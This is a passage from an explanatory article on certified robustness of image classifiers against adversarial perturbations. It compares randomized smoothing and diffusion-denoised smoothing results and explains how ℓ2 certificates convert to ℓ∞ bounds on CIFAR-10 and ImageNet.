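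Smoothing does better at the larger radius. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues had already certified 37% of ImageNet images at a radius of 1, with 57% clean accuracy, though each certificate had a small chance of being wrong and took nearly two minutes to compute. Later versions remove the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, before classifying the image. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) trained the classifier to cope with the diffusion model's errors and reported the highest certified ℓ2 accuracy yet on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For comparison, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues fooled an adversarially trained ImageNet ResNet-50 with a median perturbation of 0.80, so its robust accuracy at a radius of 1 is below 50%.

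All these certificates are for the ℓ2 norm, and they shrink when converted to ℓ∞. A perturbation that changes each of n pixel values by ε has an ℓ2 length of ε√n. The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 therefore allows an ℓ2 length of up to

(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74

which is about four times the largest radius in the table. In the other direction, an ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 guarantees safety only up to an ℓ∞ change of just under 2/255. The 73.71% that led RobustBench in 2024 was for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, so nobody should set it beside the 55.8% as if the two measured the same thing. The conversion is still useful. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), converting smoothing's ℓ2 guarantees has produced state-of-the-art certified robustness in the ℓ∞ norm.
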